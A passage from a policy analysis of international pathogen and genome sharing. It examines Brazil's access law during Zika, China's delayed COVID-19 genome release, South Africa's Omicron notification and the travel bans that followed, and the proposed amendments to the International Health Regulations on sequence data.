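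Weak surveillance caused a much longer delay than slow notification did. A genetic study cited in PAHO/WHO's *Zika-Epidemiological Report Brazil* (2016) estimated that the virus had reached the Americas between May and November 2013, more than a year before anyone detected it in Brazil. Doctors inside Brazil had no duty to report Zika cases until 17 February 2016, sixteen days after WHO declared the emergency, so there are no weekly case counts for 2015.

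All of Brazil's important warnings came before the access law took effect, so unlike Indonesia's prompt notifications in early 2008, they can't show that a country will keep notifying while it restricts samples. The later record is mixed. In the Associated Press' *Health officials want more Zika samples, data from Brazil* (2016), four WHO officials complained anonymously that Brazil was giving its partners far too little information, and one said that WHO had received no clinical or laboratory findings at all. If that was accurate, Brazil was not providing the follow-up information that Article 6(2) requires. A law on genetic material gives no obvious reason to withhold case data, though, and the director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Tom Frieden, called Brazil's government open and transparent that same week. By November 2016, PAHO was receiving information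 from the Focal Point every week.

### A law without a registration system

Brazil had regulated access to genetic resources since 2001, but the old rules left out pathogens. Brazilian scientists interviewed for *Drivers and Barriers to Pathogen- and Benefit-Sharing (PBS)* (Rizk, Bezruki and colleagues, 2022) remembered sending dengue samples abroad without trouble. Law 13,123 brought pathogens under regulation by including "microbial species" in the country's genetic heritage.

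The new law's requirements were fairly light. It authorised Brazilian scientists in advance to use genetic resources, and their main duty was to report to the authorities before publishing, patenting, selling or sharing abroad. They owed benefits only once a product reached the market. But at first they had no way to report. The law took effect on 17 November 2015. According to the dates in Fiocruz (2022), the decree regulating it followed almost six months later, and its governing council first met in July 2016. The online system opened in November 2017, more than a year after the outbreak ended. Paulo Gadelha, president of Fiocruz (the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation, Brazil's main state research institute for tropical diseases), told the Associated Press that sending samples before then counted as a crime.

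Accounts differ on how long this delayed samples. One scientist told Rizk and colleagues that the institution's lawyers needed one or two months to clear shipments. Another said that sharing resumed at the end of 2016, about a year after the law took effect. A third described two years without the instruments needed to comply, during which the law forbade all shipments. The scientists also disagreed about whether any samples left Brazil before the system opened. Some clearly did, because the CDC had examined tissue from two newborns and two fetuses by early February 2016. That week the health ministry promised the CDC two-thirds of the material from a joint field study, according to the Associated Press's *Brazil considers reforming biosecurity law amid criticism* (2016), and ministers planned to meet about a decree to loosen the rules.

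The figure of fewer than 20 samples was an estimate by foreign scientists, which Marcos Espinal, a PAHO official, agreed was probably right. It covers all the months since Brazil had found Zika, including six before the new law took effect. Few samples seem to have been shared in those six months either, perhaps because foreign laboratories saw little reason to ask for a virus that caused a mild rash.

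Scientists also held back for reasons other than the law. Several told Rizk and colleagues that they had received too little from earlier collaborations and wanted legal guarantees of a share in tests and vaccines. One was angry that foreigners wanted specimens while nobody helped the affected mothers, and threatened to lock up the collection. This was linkage by individual scientists rather than the state. The law could also block a bargain that both sides wanted. Another scientist was offered equipment, fellowships and a prominent place on publications in return for Zika samples, but could not legally send them.

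### Samples from Puerto Rico

Foreign laboratories resorted to strains from outside Brazil. The CDC was refining its tests with virus from a 2013 outbreak in French Polynesia, English researchers used samples from Micronesia, and Spain had a Ugandan strain. Jonas Schmidt-Chanasit, a virologist in Hamburg, told the Associated Press that some researchers got Brazilian samples through a private laboratory, from rich patients who wanted a diagnosis.

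The United States reported local transmission in the US territory of Puerto Rico on 30 December 2015, six weeks after Brazil's law took effect. By early February, US researchers were sequencing the virus from Puerto Rican samples. According to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* (Horsington, Abbeloos and colleagues, 2023), this made negotiating access with Brazil unnecessary.

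That is right about the virus, but researchers also needed specimens from babies with microcephaly and their mothers, most of whom were in Brazil. In February 2016 they were trying to find out whether Zika caused the condition. A US official told the Associated Press that the Brazilian material was too scarce to settle the question or to develop accurate tests. But Sylvie Briand of WHO said the latest strains weren't essential because Zika mutates more slowly than flu, and Frieden said the problems with specimens had not undermined the response so far.

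Puerto Rico also shows how quickly a country can lose its bargaining position. A state can set terms for sharing a virus only while others can't get it elsewhere, and an outbreak dangerous enough to make the virus valuable will often spread. One researcher whom Rizk and colleagues interviewed said that getting a pathogen in such cases was just a matter of waiting. Waiting is a terrible solution for public health, since the samples become available because the disease has arrived.

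It is hard to say how much delay the shortage caused. Peeling, Fongwen and colleagues (2025), in *Specimen and data sharing to advance research and development on Zika virus*, write that poor access to specimens and data led to "substantial delays" in diagnostic tests, but they don't say how long the delays were. *Imperfect diagnosis*, a history of Zika testing, lists other causes. Scientists knew little about how long the virus stays in the blood or how the immune system responds to it, and developers had no reference materials for checking their products. These causes overlap with the shortage, because making reference materials also requires specimens.

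### How long do access laws delay samples?

Measuring the effect of access laws across countries would require records of when laboratories asked for a pathogen, when they received it and what caused any delay, but hardly anyone keeps such records. Rizk and colleagues found only one public database that tracks pathogens across borders, and it covers only flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. It held 2,601 records from 1998 to 2019. The United States had sent 59 percent of the viruses and received 41 percent. These figures show who exchanges flu viruses with whom, but not how long a country took to release one.

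The rest of their evidence came from 86 interviews and 26 contracts, only four of them signed. In Brazil they asked 43 people for interviews and spoke to 13, two of them informally. Researchers generally said that they got the pathogens they wanted outside emergencies, but they also said that they often didn't ask countries where they expected difficulties. A count of delayed shipments would miss the requests that researchers never made, so it could make access laws look like less of an obstacle than they are.

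A short delay could do the most visible harm with seasonal flu, because WHO recommends vaccine strains twice a year and a virus that arrives after one meeting has to wait for the next. In 2019 the World Health Assembly asked WHO to identify specific cases in which the sharing of flu viruses had been hindered. Such a list can show that delays happen, but not how often unless someone also counts the shipments that arrived on time. It also depends on reports from laboratories that want the viruses.

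The longest recorded delay in sharing a flu virus after 2011 had little to do with access paperwork. Rourke (2020), in *Restricting Access to Pathogen Samples and Epidemiological Data*, cites press reports from August 2018 that China had withheld samples of H7N9, another bird flu, from the US CDC for more than a year. The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework covers this virus and offers standard terms for sharing it. Political tension between China and the United States was rising at the time and may explain the delay better than any law on genetic resources.

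The veterinary evidence comes mostly from foot-and-mouth disease, a viral infection of cattle, pigs and sheep. It is a useful comparison with Zika because vaccine makers have no alternative source of the virus like Puerto Rico. Trade rules stop infected animals from leaving the regions where the disease is common, so vaccine makers can't get the virus from an infected traveller and must ask the country of origin. They also need new strains because the virus changes quickly.

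Horsington and colleagues report that access laws have hardly affected diagnosis of foot-and-mouth disease, because most governments don't count identifying a virus as "utilisation", the research and development that the Nagoya Protocol regulates. Reference laboratories tested more than 10,000 samples from 64 countries between 2018 and 2022. Making a vaccine from the virus does count as utilisation, and at least one manufacturer said that, as far as it knew, no company had completed the consent process for a foot-and-mouth virus in a country that had begun to apply access rules.

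Horsington and colleagues don't support that result with figures on how many companies applied, to which countries, or how long they waited. They note that commercial confidentiality often keeps manufacturers from disclosing how they get their strains. The paper's authors included employees of vaccine companies, and it blames provider countries for expecting too much money from a vaccine with low profits, a view that reflects one side of the negotiation. Horsington and colleagues also concede that no major animal epidemic has yet followed from a country blocking a strain that existing vaccines couldn't control.

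Geng and Yu (2026), in *Navigating the policy landscape*, show how common such laws have become. They searched for binding rules in all 193 UN member states and found 93 whose access laws cover pathogens, with three more unclear. Of those 93:

- 75 require a permit, consent or some other condition before access;
- 56 require a contract;
- 55 make benefit-sharing mandatory;
- 82 provide for both fines and criminal liability;
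- 21 expressly cover sequence data, 29 exclude them, and most of the rest don't mention them.

In principle, many scientists could therefore face the threat that stopped those in Brazil. But Geng and Yu warn that their coding of what the laws contain does not show how often or how quickly officials apply them. A country with strict rules and an efficient office might release a virus in days, while one with no access law might take months to issue an export permit.

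The effect of access laws is hard to isolate because other obstacles also slow sharing. Peeling and colleagues list ethics committees that forbid sharing, studies with no money to store specimens, slow contracts between laboratories, and complicated import and export rules. Finding and characterising specimens can take one to four years even for the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development and whose job includes obtaining specimens. *Specimen sharing for epidemic preparedness* gives one of the few measured delays: during Zika research, Colombia's health ministry typically took one to two months to approve sending specimens to a reference laboratory in France, on top of approval by a local ethics board. Some of that delay would presumably have remained without access legislation.

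The evidence shows that access laws sometimes delay samples by months, especially when a law is new and officials haven't worked out how to apply it. There is too little evidence to estimate the average delay.

### Access laws and notification

No study discussed here measures an effect of access laws on notification or attributes a late notification to such a law. The people Rizk and colleagues interviewed rarely mentioned the International Health Regulations. In 2012, the world learned of the MERS coronavirus from a ProMED post rather than from Saudi Arabia. The Saudi government's dispute with a Dutch laboratory over samples and a patent began later, so it can't have caused that silence.

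An access law could still delay a warning by delaying a diagnosis. Brazil had its own reference laboratories, but smaller countries relied on foreign ones. El Salvador reported ten suspected Zika cases to PAHO on 16 November 2015. The CDC found the virus in three Salvadoran samples on 19 November, and El Salvador reported the result five days later. If a ministry had taken two months to approve the export of those samples, confirmation would have slipped into the new year. That need not have delayed the notification, because El Salvador had reported its cases while they were only suspected. But a government that insists on laboratory confirmation before it notifies would have to wait until it had approved the export. Exempting diagnosis from access laws, as many countries do, largely removes this risk.

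### Using a virus first and agreeing terms later

The Nagoya Protocol's emergency clause, Article 8(b), requires parties to "pay due regard" to present or imminent health emergencies when they write their access laws, and allows them to consider the need for fast access and fast benefit-sharing. It does not allow a laboratory to use a virus without the consent that national law requires. Rourke reads it as a call to speed up the access process without skipping it. Few countries have put the clause into national law, according to Horsington and colleagues, and fewer still have created a fast track for pathogens. The clause did not bind Brazil during the Zika outbreak, because Brazil ratified the Protocol only in 2021.

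The European Union's rule is more definite. Regulation 511/2014 requires laboratories and companies in the EU to check for themselves that they meet the Protocol's conditions for foreign material. Article 4(8) postpones this duty for a pathogen that is causing, or probably causing, a PHEIC or a serious cross-border health threat in Europe. A laboratory or company can start work at once but must have its documents in order within three months of starting or one month of the emergency ending, whichever comes first. If it misses the deadline, it must stop work. It also loses the postponement as soon as it seeks to sell a product, and it may not claim a patent or any other exclusive right without consent and agreed terms.

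The three-month exemption is short. If Brazil had already been a party to the Protocol, the Regulation would have applied to its viruses. A German laboratory that began work on a Brazilian strain on 1 February 2016, the day of the PHEIC declaration, would then have had to stop on 1 May, ten days before Brazil published the decree regulating its law. The exemption also covers only European checks, so a Brazilian scientist who sends the sample still risks prosecution at home.

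Brazil has since tried settling terms in advance. Its scientists can now sign one contract with a foreign institution that covers several shipments over ten years, instead of a new contract for each shipment. They still complain of slow permits and of samples spoiling in ports.

States have reasons to distrust arrangements that leave the terms for later. Liberia had no rules on sharing pathogens when Ebola arrived in 2014, and Rizk and colleagues describe untracked samples going to Guinea, Senegal, France and elsewhere without legally binding contracts. Liberia negotiated seriously only afterwards. It kept legal ownership of the samples it sent to the United States and obtained help with its laboratories. A large trial of an Ebola vaccine had begun in Liberia, but none of the agreements gave the country a legal right to the vaccine.

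## COVID-19 in China and Omicron in South Africa

Neither China in January 2020 nor South Africa in November 2021 seems to have asked for anything in return for sharing a virus or its genome. *Global health landscape challenges triggered by COVID-19* notes that access to the pathogen was not an issue in this pandemic, whereas in the 2009 flu pandemic some countries hesitated to share strains without a promise of affordable vaccines. So any delay in these two cases must have had other causes. China held back the genome for more than a week and important facts about the disease for longer. South Africa told WHO about a new variant two days after identifying it, and other countries began restricting travel from southern Africa within days.

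### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

The first known patient fell ill on 8 December according to the Chinese authorities, or on 1 December according to doctors who treated the early cases. Nobody could have been expected to recognise a new disease from one case of pneumonia. The first clear signs came on 27 December, when a company testing samples for a Wuhan hospital telephoned to say it had found a new coronavirus. The same day Zhang Jixian, a doctor at another hospital, reported three members of one family with unexplained pneumonia, and her hospital told the district disease control office.

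Most of the dates below come from *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology by the US Congressional Research Service. Others come from *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), which the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response wrote for a review that WHO's member states had requested.

| Date | Reports of the outbreak | Genome and samples |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A doctor reports a family cluster | A company identifies a new coronavirus |
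| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices, which leak online | |
| 31 December | Wuhan alerts Beijing; WHO headquarters sees a ProMED post | |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO formally asks China to verify the outbreak | Hubei province reportedly orders companies to stop testing and destroy samples |
| 2 January | | The Wuhan Institute of Virology decodes almost the whole genome |
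| 3 January | Chinese officials brief WHO | The National Health Commission restricts publication and samples |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments | A Shanghai team finishes its own genome |
| 11 January | | The Shanghai team publishes; state laboratories follow |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China | WHO publishes a test protocol |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people | |
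| 28 January | | China has still not given WHO samples |
| 30 January | WHO declares a PHEIC | |

China does not appear to have notified WHO on its own initiative. A ProMED user posted a machine translation of a Chinese news story about the leaked notices, WHO headquarters saw the post, and WHO's China office asked the government to verify the outbreak. The government took about two days to answer. Michael Ryan, the head of WHO's emergencies programme, later said that states have 24 to 48 hours to reply, but the Regulations allow only 24.

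If the briefing of 3 January counts as notification, it came seven days after the first clear signs on 27 December, but only three days after Wuhan alerted Beijing. The Regulations give a national government about three days to assess an event and report it, so China could argue that it was on time, or nearly so. However, on 30 December a Wuhan hospital received a laboratory report saying that a patient had SARS, a disease that states must notify after a single case. The doctors who read the report did not know it was wrong.

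China reported COVID-19 much faster than it had reported SARS. *Lessons Learnt From the COVID-19 Pandemic* dates the first SARS cases to mid-November 2002 and the first report to WHO to 10 February 2003, about twelve weeks later. The 2005 revision of the Regulations may partly explain the faster reporting, but smartphones probably helped too. Someone leaked the first urgent notice about COVID-19 within 12 minutes, and by 1 January, two days before China briefed WHO, Taiwan and Hong Kong had said they would screen travellers.

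### Nine days with a finished genome

The material delay for the genome was eight days, from the briefing on 3 January to publication on 11 January. *Implementation of a COVID-19 Genomic Surveillance Regional Network for Latin America* gives ten days because it counts from late December, when WHO first heard of the outbreak. Both figures start the count at the warning. Several laboratories had finished the genome earlier or soon afterwards:

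| Laboratory | Genome finished | Days until the first publication on 11 January |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Pathogen Biology, Beijing | By 28 December (nearly complete) | 14 |
| Wuhan Institute of Virology | 2 January | 9 |
| China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention | 3 or 7 January (accounts differ) | 8 or 4 |
| Zhang Yongzhen's team, Shanghai | 5 January | 6 |

Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist at Fudan University, received samples on 3 January and took only two days to sequence the virus's genome.

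Most of the remaining delay resulted from an order issued on 3 January by the National Health Commission, China's health ministry. It told institutions not to publish anything about the unknown disease, and to hand their samples to designated laboratories or destroy them. Commission officials later said they had wanted to prevent an accidental release of the pathogen, and to have four state laboratories identify it at the same time so that the results would be consistent. The risk of accidental release is a fair reason to control samples, but not to withhold a genome sequence, which can't infect anyone. Cross-checking might justify a wait of a few days, but by 5 January three government laboratories and Zhang's team had all decoded the virus.

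*China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an Associated Press investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, draws on dozens of interviews, internal documents and recordings of WHO meetings. It attributes the delay to tight control of information and competition within the Chinese public health system. The events of 11 January fit that explanation. An Australian colleague posted the genome for Zhang's team without waiting for the authorities, and within about a day state laboratories published the sequences they had held for days. On 12 January Shanghai's health commission closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" and gave no reason. An investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) found that as early as 6 January, officials in Beijing had closed the laboratory of a scientist who sequenced the virus.

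The 28 December genome had left China. Lili Ren, a virologist at the Beijing institute, uploaded it to GenBank, a public database run by the US government, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China's Lack of COVID-19 Transparency*. The statement comes from the committee's Republicans, who use it to attack the Chinese government, but the upload is documented. The Portland Press Herald reports that GenBank's reviewers emailed Ren three days after the upload to say the entry needed more annotations, and deleted it on 16 January after she had not resubmitted it. Her reasons are unknown, though the commission's order, which came three days after GenBank's email, may be one of them. For over two weeks, the US government's database held a nearly complete genome of the virus, apparently without the government's knowledge.

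WHO published its first test protocol on 13 January, two days after the genome came out, so releasing the genome on 2 January might have made a test available about a week earlier. On 8 January a woman with the virus flew from Wuhan to Thailand. Scientists in Bangkok worked out that she had a new coronavirus, but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with.

China took even longer to share physical samples. It had shared none by 28 January, 25 days after it briefed WHO, and the US Secretary of State was still complaining about missing isolates and specimens on 6 May. By then the delay mattered less for making tests and vaccines, because laboratories elsewhere could get the virus from their own patients, as American researchers had done with Zika in Puerto Rico.

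### What China left out

The most harmful delay was probably in sharing follow-up information. Zhang Jixian, the doctor who reported the family cluster, later said that three relatives were unlikely to fall ill at once unless the disease was infectious. On 5 January WHO, relying on Chinese investigators, reported no evidence of significant spread between people. China confirmed such spread on 20 January, 24 days after her report. One patient who had surgery in Wuhan on 7 January infected 14 medical staff, but the authorities did not disclose infections among health workers until 20 January.

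Local politics seems to explain part of this silence. Wuhan's health commission published no updates while the city's congress met from 6 to 10 January. It then reported no new infections for almost all of the provincial congress, which met from 12 to 17 January. The city's mayor said on television that national law had prevented Wuhan from releasing information without permission from higher authorities. Doctors also had reason to keep quiet. Police had disciplined at least eight people for "spreading rumors", and on 3 January they made Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned former classmates, sign a letter of reprimand.

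The Los Angeles Times reported that WHO waited at least two weeks after the genome came out for detailed patient data. WHO officials complained in internal meetings that China was stalling while technically meeting its obligations, but praised China in public, most likely to get more information from it. Their view of China's compliance was too lenient, given the duty under Article 6(2) to keep WHO informed, but the article sets no deadline, so it is hard to say on which day China broke it. According to later Chinese data, the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January.

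In its main report, *COVID-19* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response found fault with the procedure as well as the flow of information. It concluded that the Regulations "constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". News and data now travel almost instantly, while WHO still has to verify reports step by step and keep much of what it learns confidential. The Panel thought that WHO could have told countries to assume the virus was spreading between people until someone showed otherwise, and that the outbreak probably qualified as a PHEIC by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one. The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" because most governments did little even after the declaration, so earlier warning would not have been enough by itself.

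The legal separation between outbreak notification and pathogen sharing did little to help in Wuhan, because the National Health Commission controlled both the news of the outbreak and the samples, and restricted both in a single order. China did not trade the warning for anything, so the separation did not fail in the way its critics might expect.

### Omicron, November 2021

South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 22 November 2021, in a sample taken on 9 November, according to The Conversation. They consulted colleagues in the country's genomic surveillance network and the government, which notified WHO on 24 November, two days after the scientists identified the variant.

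The delay is longer if counted from the first infection. *Genetic diversity and spread dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 variants present in African populations* reports that scientists first found Omicron in samples taken on 11 November in Botswana and 14 November in South Africa, and later in one from 8 November. *Genomic Perspectives on the Emerging SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Variant* dates the earliest known sample to 5 November, in South Africa. The notification came 19 days after that sample was taken, but scientists had identified the variant for only the last two of those days.

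Sequence data was not materially delayed, because the first Omicron genome appeared on 22 November, two days before the notification, on GISAID, the database where most laboratories share virus genomes. It came from a traveller who had flown from South Africa to Hong Kong on 11 November. With that genome public, South Africa could not have kept the variant secret for long. It still deserves credit for warning quickly, since one traveller's genome would not have shown that the variant was taking over in a South African province. All 77 samples that scientists analysed from Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg, for 12 to 20 November were Omicron, according to *SARS‐CoV‐2 Omicron variant*.

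South Africa's health ministry and scientists announced the variant on Thursday 25 November. DW's *COVID* (2021) reports that the next day WHO classed it as a variant of concern and all 27 EU states agreed to suspend travel from seven southern African countries. The United States announced limits on travel from eight countries, starting on Monday 29 November. The United Kingdom barred travellers from six countries, except its own nationals and residents. WHO had advised against such bans, as Al Jazeera's *UK, Germany, Italy confirm cases of Omicron coronavirus variant* (2021) noted. By about the start of December, more than fifty countries had introduced new travel restrictions, including both general restrictions and bans aimed at southern Africa, according to Akarinohon's *Timeline of the SARS CoV 2 Omicron variant*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

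The bans covered a region, not only the places with known cases. The British list in the BBC's *Covid* includes Namibia, Zimbabwe, Lesotho and Eswatini, which the BBC did not name among the places that had identified the variant. Belgium had identified it but was not on the list. The Dutch health ministry later traced the Netherlands' first cases to 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had notified anyone.

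The cost of the travel bans to South Africa is hard to isolate. The bans arrived at the start of the summer tourist season, so hotels and airlines lost business. But the country's daily cases also rose from a few hundred to more than 10,000 by 3 December, and many visitors would have cancelled anyway. An estimate of the bans' cost would have to subtract those cancellations and include the losses of neighbouring countries that had reported nothing.

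In a news story reposted by the blog plawiuk (2021), the South African foreign ministry said, "Excellent science should be applauded and not punished." Its complaint about the travel bans was fair, especially because the risk of such bans had itself counted as a reason to notify.

### Why governments report late

The idea that governments hide outbreaks to protect trade is old. Villarreal finds that delegates at the 1893 Dresden conference worried about "prejudices against commercial interests", and that a former deputy head of WHO made a similar point in 1968. His historical and legal evidence shows that officials have long expected to lose money by reporting, but it can't show how many days that expectation delays a typical report.

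Measuring this would mean comparing reporting times between countries that stood to lose different amounts of trade or tourism, while allowing for differences in their laboratories and political systems. The comparison would miss the outbreaks that governments hid completely, where fear mattered most.

Many countries lack the capacity to detect outbreaks early. Patel and George, in *Updating the International Health Regulations*, cite a 2014 count in which only 64 of 194 WHO member states had the surveillance, laboratory and other capacities that the Regulations require. A later review of 182 countries found that about half had adequate operational readiness. Both relied on countries' assessments of themselves, so actual capacity may be lower. In much of the world, a late report may simply mean that nobody had recognised the outbreak. That doesn't explain the delay in Wuhan, where companies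 and state institutes identified the virus within days. Differences in capacity may help explain why South Africa, which had a national sequencing network, was the country that raised the alarm about Omicron.

The George Herald (2021), a South African newspaper, noted that travel bans could discourage countries from sharing data. Bans could also discourage countries from collecting it, which would be harder to notice. The duty to notify only applies to events that a state has found, and a country that sequences few viruses will rarely find a new variant. South Africa was exposed to the bans because its laboratories were good. A government that fears similar bans can spend less on looking for variants instead of hiding what it finds.

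Sequence databases give a partial measure of openness. By June 2023, laboratories in 216 countries and territories had shared over 15.8 million genomes of the COVID-19 virus through GISAID, according to *Surveillance for variants of SARS-CoV-2 to inform risk assessments*. They shared 14,502 flu sequences from human samples in 2020. These totals show how much countries shared, but not how fast. Speed can be measured by the time between the collection of each sample and the appearance of its genome, which was at most 11 days for the traveller in Hong Kong.

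A long gap of this kind does not prove reluctance, because samples may wait for transport or a laboratory may sequence them in batches to save money. A short average can also mislead, because the database contains only what laboratories submitted. Ren's genome of 28 December never appeared in GenBank, so its delay would not count towards China's average.

A country that releases data quickly once may not keep sharing it. In *Moral imperative for immediate release of 2019-nCoV sequence data*, a February 2020 editorial in a Chinese science journal, Wu and Poo (2020) complained that the release of virus genomes seemed to have slowed just as the need for them grew.

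The cases of China and South Africa suggest that legally separating the duty to warn from any bargain over samples removes only one motive for delay, the hope of getting something in return. Governments still fear foreign travel bans, and local officials still fear their superiors. Fear of bans doesn't always prevent reporting. South Africa's government reported Omicron in November 2021 even though it must have known bans might follow, since countries had been closing their borders to each other for almost two years. A poorer government, or one more dependent on tourism, might not report in the same position.

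### Paying or protecting countries that report

An obvious remedy is to reduce the economic harm countries face when they report outbreaks. In an article cited by Patel and George, the lawyer David Bishop argued after SARS that WHO must give countries greater economic incentives to comply with the Regulations. Such incentives could include a fund that compensates countries for trade and travel lost after a prompt notification, or a firm rule against bans on countries that report.

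The objection to a compensation fund is that it would make warnings subject to bargaining again. A minister may delay a notification until the fund confirms that it will pay, or hold back the next report because the last claim is still unpaid. Indonesia stopped sending flu viruses partly because it believed that others had broken their promises. Late payments from the fund could lead countries to withhold warnings over a similar grievance, which would be far more dangerous than withholding viruses.

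Careful drafting can deal with the legal half of this objection. The duty to notify could stay as it is, legally separate from compensation. Compensation would be paid afterwards, and governments would have no right to stay silent if it didn't arrive. The practical half is harder, because governments remember unpaid claims whatever the text says. The fund would also need to decide how much of a loss came from the bans and how much from the disease. A fixed payment for every early notification would avoid that dispute but reward trivial alarms.

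One advantage of protecting every state from travel bans, including those that reported late, is that nobody would have anything to trade. But closing a border is sometimes reasonable. WHO advised against travel restrictions on China on 5 and 9 January 2020, while infected people were flying out of Wuhan. A strict rule protecting South Africa in 2021 would also have protected those flights. The Independent Panel already criticises the Regulations for emphasising what governments should not do more than what they should. Few governments would promise to keep their borders open to a disease they knew almost nothing about.

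Compensation is the better of the two, because it lets other countries take precautions without leaving the country that warned them to bear the whole cost. It would probably have helped South Africa, but it would have done much less in Wuhan, where people kept quiet because they were worried about the police and their own superiors. Compensation would not have protected them from either.

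## The 2022–2024 negotiations on adding sequence data to the International Health Regulations

When a Shanghai team published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, laboratories abroad could use it to recognise the disease in their patients, and companies could use it to design vaccines. International law has separate rules for outbreak warnings and for the materials used to develop products such as vaccines, and sequence data doesn't fit neatly under either. The weak point in the American case against Indonesia was that a vial of virus is hard to call "information". The word fits a genome much better because a genome is text.

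New variants make it even harder to separate outbreak reports from sequence data, because scientists identify variants by their genomes. South Africa could hardly have explained to WHO why Omicron was worrying without describing its mutations. But anyone with a complete list of mutations can reconstruct the genome by making the listed changes to the published genome of the original virus. A government that reports its laboratory results in full may therefore give away the sequence data it wanted to bargain over.

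Governments' views on sequence data mostly depend on whether they expect to provide genetic resources or use them. According to *Sharing Pathogen Sequence Data for Global Scientific Research under the Nagoya Protocol*, richer countries, which use most of the resources, mainly promote open exchange, while poorer, biodiverse countries want to restrict access so they can claim a fair share of the revenue.

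WHO's member states brought this disagreement into the International Health Regulations (IHR) in 2022, when they agreed to consider amendments. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, count more than 300 proposed amendments in sixteen submissions, four of which came from regional groups. A working group of member states negotiated the proposals from November 2022 until 1 June 2024. A Review Committee of experts, which included Gostin, had four months to advise on them.

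### Rival proposals for Article 6

Article 6(2) lists the information that a state must keep sending WHO after notifying it of an outbreak. An annotated version of WHO's *Article-by-Article compilation of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023) shows which governments wanted to add sequence data to the list, and on what terms.

| Proposed by | What a state would have to share | Condition |
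|---|---|---|
| United States, New Zealand | Genetic sequence data | None added |
| Indonesia | Genome sequence data | None added |
| Russia, for the Eurasian Economic Union | Genome sequencing data | "If available" |
| European Union | Microbial and genomic data, plus epidemiological and clinical data | Only if an infectious agent caused the event |
| Malaysia | Sequence data | Depends on each state's capacity and national law |
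| African Group | No sequence data | Until a benefit-sharing mechanism works |

The governments' positions didn't split neatly between rich and poor countries. Indonesia, which had once withheld its bird flu viruses, proposed adding genome data without attaching any condition about benefits. The proposals to add sequence data would have required less than they seem to. Article 6(2) covers only information "available" to the state, and its list begins with "where possible". A country without a sequencing machine would therefore not have had to produce a genome.

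Malaysia's condition could have made the duty nearly meaningless. Geng and Yu found that some national access laws expressly cover sequence data, and under Malaysia's wording those laws could have decided whether WHO received a genome. Other governments could later have reduced their obligations under the Regulations by passing similar laws.

The African Group wanted a new paragraph in Article 6 under which the Regulations would not require states to share sequence data. States would consider sharing it only once WHO's members had agreed on a mechanism for access and benefit-sharing, with standard contracts, and that mechanism was "operational and effective in delivering fair and equitable benefit sharing".

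This was a demanding condition. The paragraph named nobody to judge whether the mechanism was effective, so a dissatisfied government could always have argued that it wasn't. Even with an effective mechanism, states would only have had to consider sharing. The paragraph also covered "genetic sequence data or information", and a government looking for an excuse might have read "information" broadly enough to include ordinary laboratory findings. The African Group probably didn't mean that, since the rest of the paragraph is about genetic material, but a clause next to the duty to notify should be clearer.

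The invented outbreak from the first section can show the difference between the proposals. There, the national laboratory published the genome ten days after the ministry notified WHO. Suppose it had finished the genome on day three and spent the next week waiting for permission to release it:

- Under the American proposal, the ministry would have owed WHO the genome from day three, though "timely" sets no exact deadline.
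- Under Malaysia's, it could have waited if national law required a permit.
- Under the African Group's, it would have owed WHO no genome on any day.

None of these clauses would have changed the ministry's deadline for notifying WHO. The African Group wanted to attach conditions only to the sharing of sequence data, and paragraph 1 of Article 6 would still have required countries to warn WHO unconditionally.

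In separate proposals on notification, India, Malaysia, New Zealand, Russia and the United States asked for Article 6(1) to give states 48 hours to assess an event, starting when the National IHR Focal Point received the information. This would have made the 48 hours in Annex 1 a deadline for each event.

### Samples within a fixed number of hours

The European Union's proposal went beyond sequence data. It would have added a paragraph to Article 7, which deals with unexpected or unusual events. A state that had notified an outbreak would have had to give WHO "microbial and genetic material and samples" within a fixed number of hours after the samples became available. The EU left the number blank and added a note that the rule might belong in the pandemic agreement that governments were negotiating at the same time.

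This would have settled the old argument with Indonesia in favour of the American side, at least for the future. The Regulations would also have required countries to hand over pathogen material and offered them nothing in return. The blank deadline mattered less, although many countries would have found it difficult to ship live viruses within a limit set in hours.

### What the Review Committee advised

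WHO's *Reference document* prints the Review Committee's advice beside each proposal. The Committee considered it "generally appropriate" to require states to share sequence data, and preferred the wording "genetic sequence data if available". It thought the EU's longer list would make reporting more burdensome, and warned that Malaysia's version would leave states arguing over whether availability and national law were the only limits on the duty.

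The Committee recommended that states design a multilateral mechanism covering both sequence data and benefits, consistent with the Nagoya Protocol. It had discussed the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework as an example. The recommendation gave each side part of what it wanted, but the Committee did not directly address the African Group's condition. It left open the Group's main question, which was whether a state would have to share genomes while the mechanism was still being negotiated.

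The Committee also noted that laboratories share genomes through public databases that WHO doesn't run, and that this sharing isn't directly associated with national authorities. The Shanghai team, for example, shared its genome without waiting for the Chinese authorities. A duty on governments would therefore not cover much of this sharing. It would matter most when a government withholds a genome, as China did.

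The Committee was more cautious about the EU's proposal on samples. It doubted whether WHO had the mandate and facilities to receive them, and raised the question of liability. It wanted states to address benefit-sharing under the Convention on Biological Diversity and the Nagoya Protocol. It called a limit in hours impractical and suggested "as soon as possible" instead. It also called the proposal largely redundant because Article 6 already covered most of what it would do. This reasoning is hard to follow, since the Committee had just observed that the Article 6 proposals did not mention samples.

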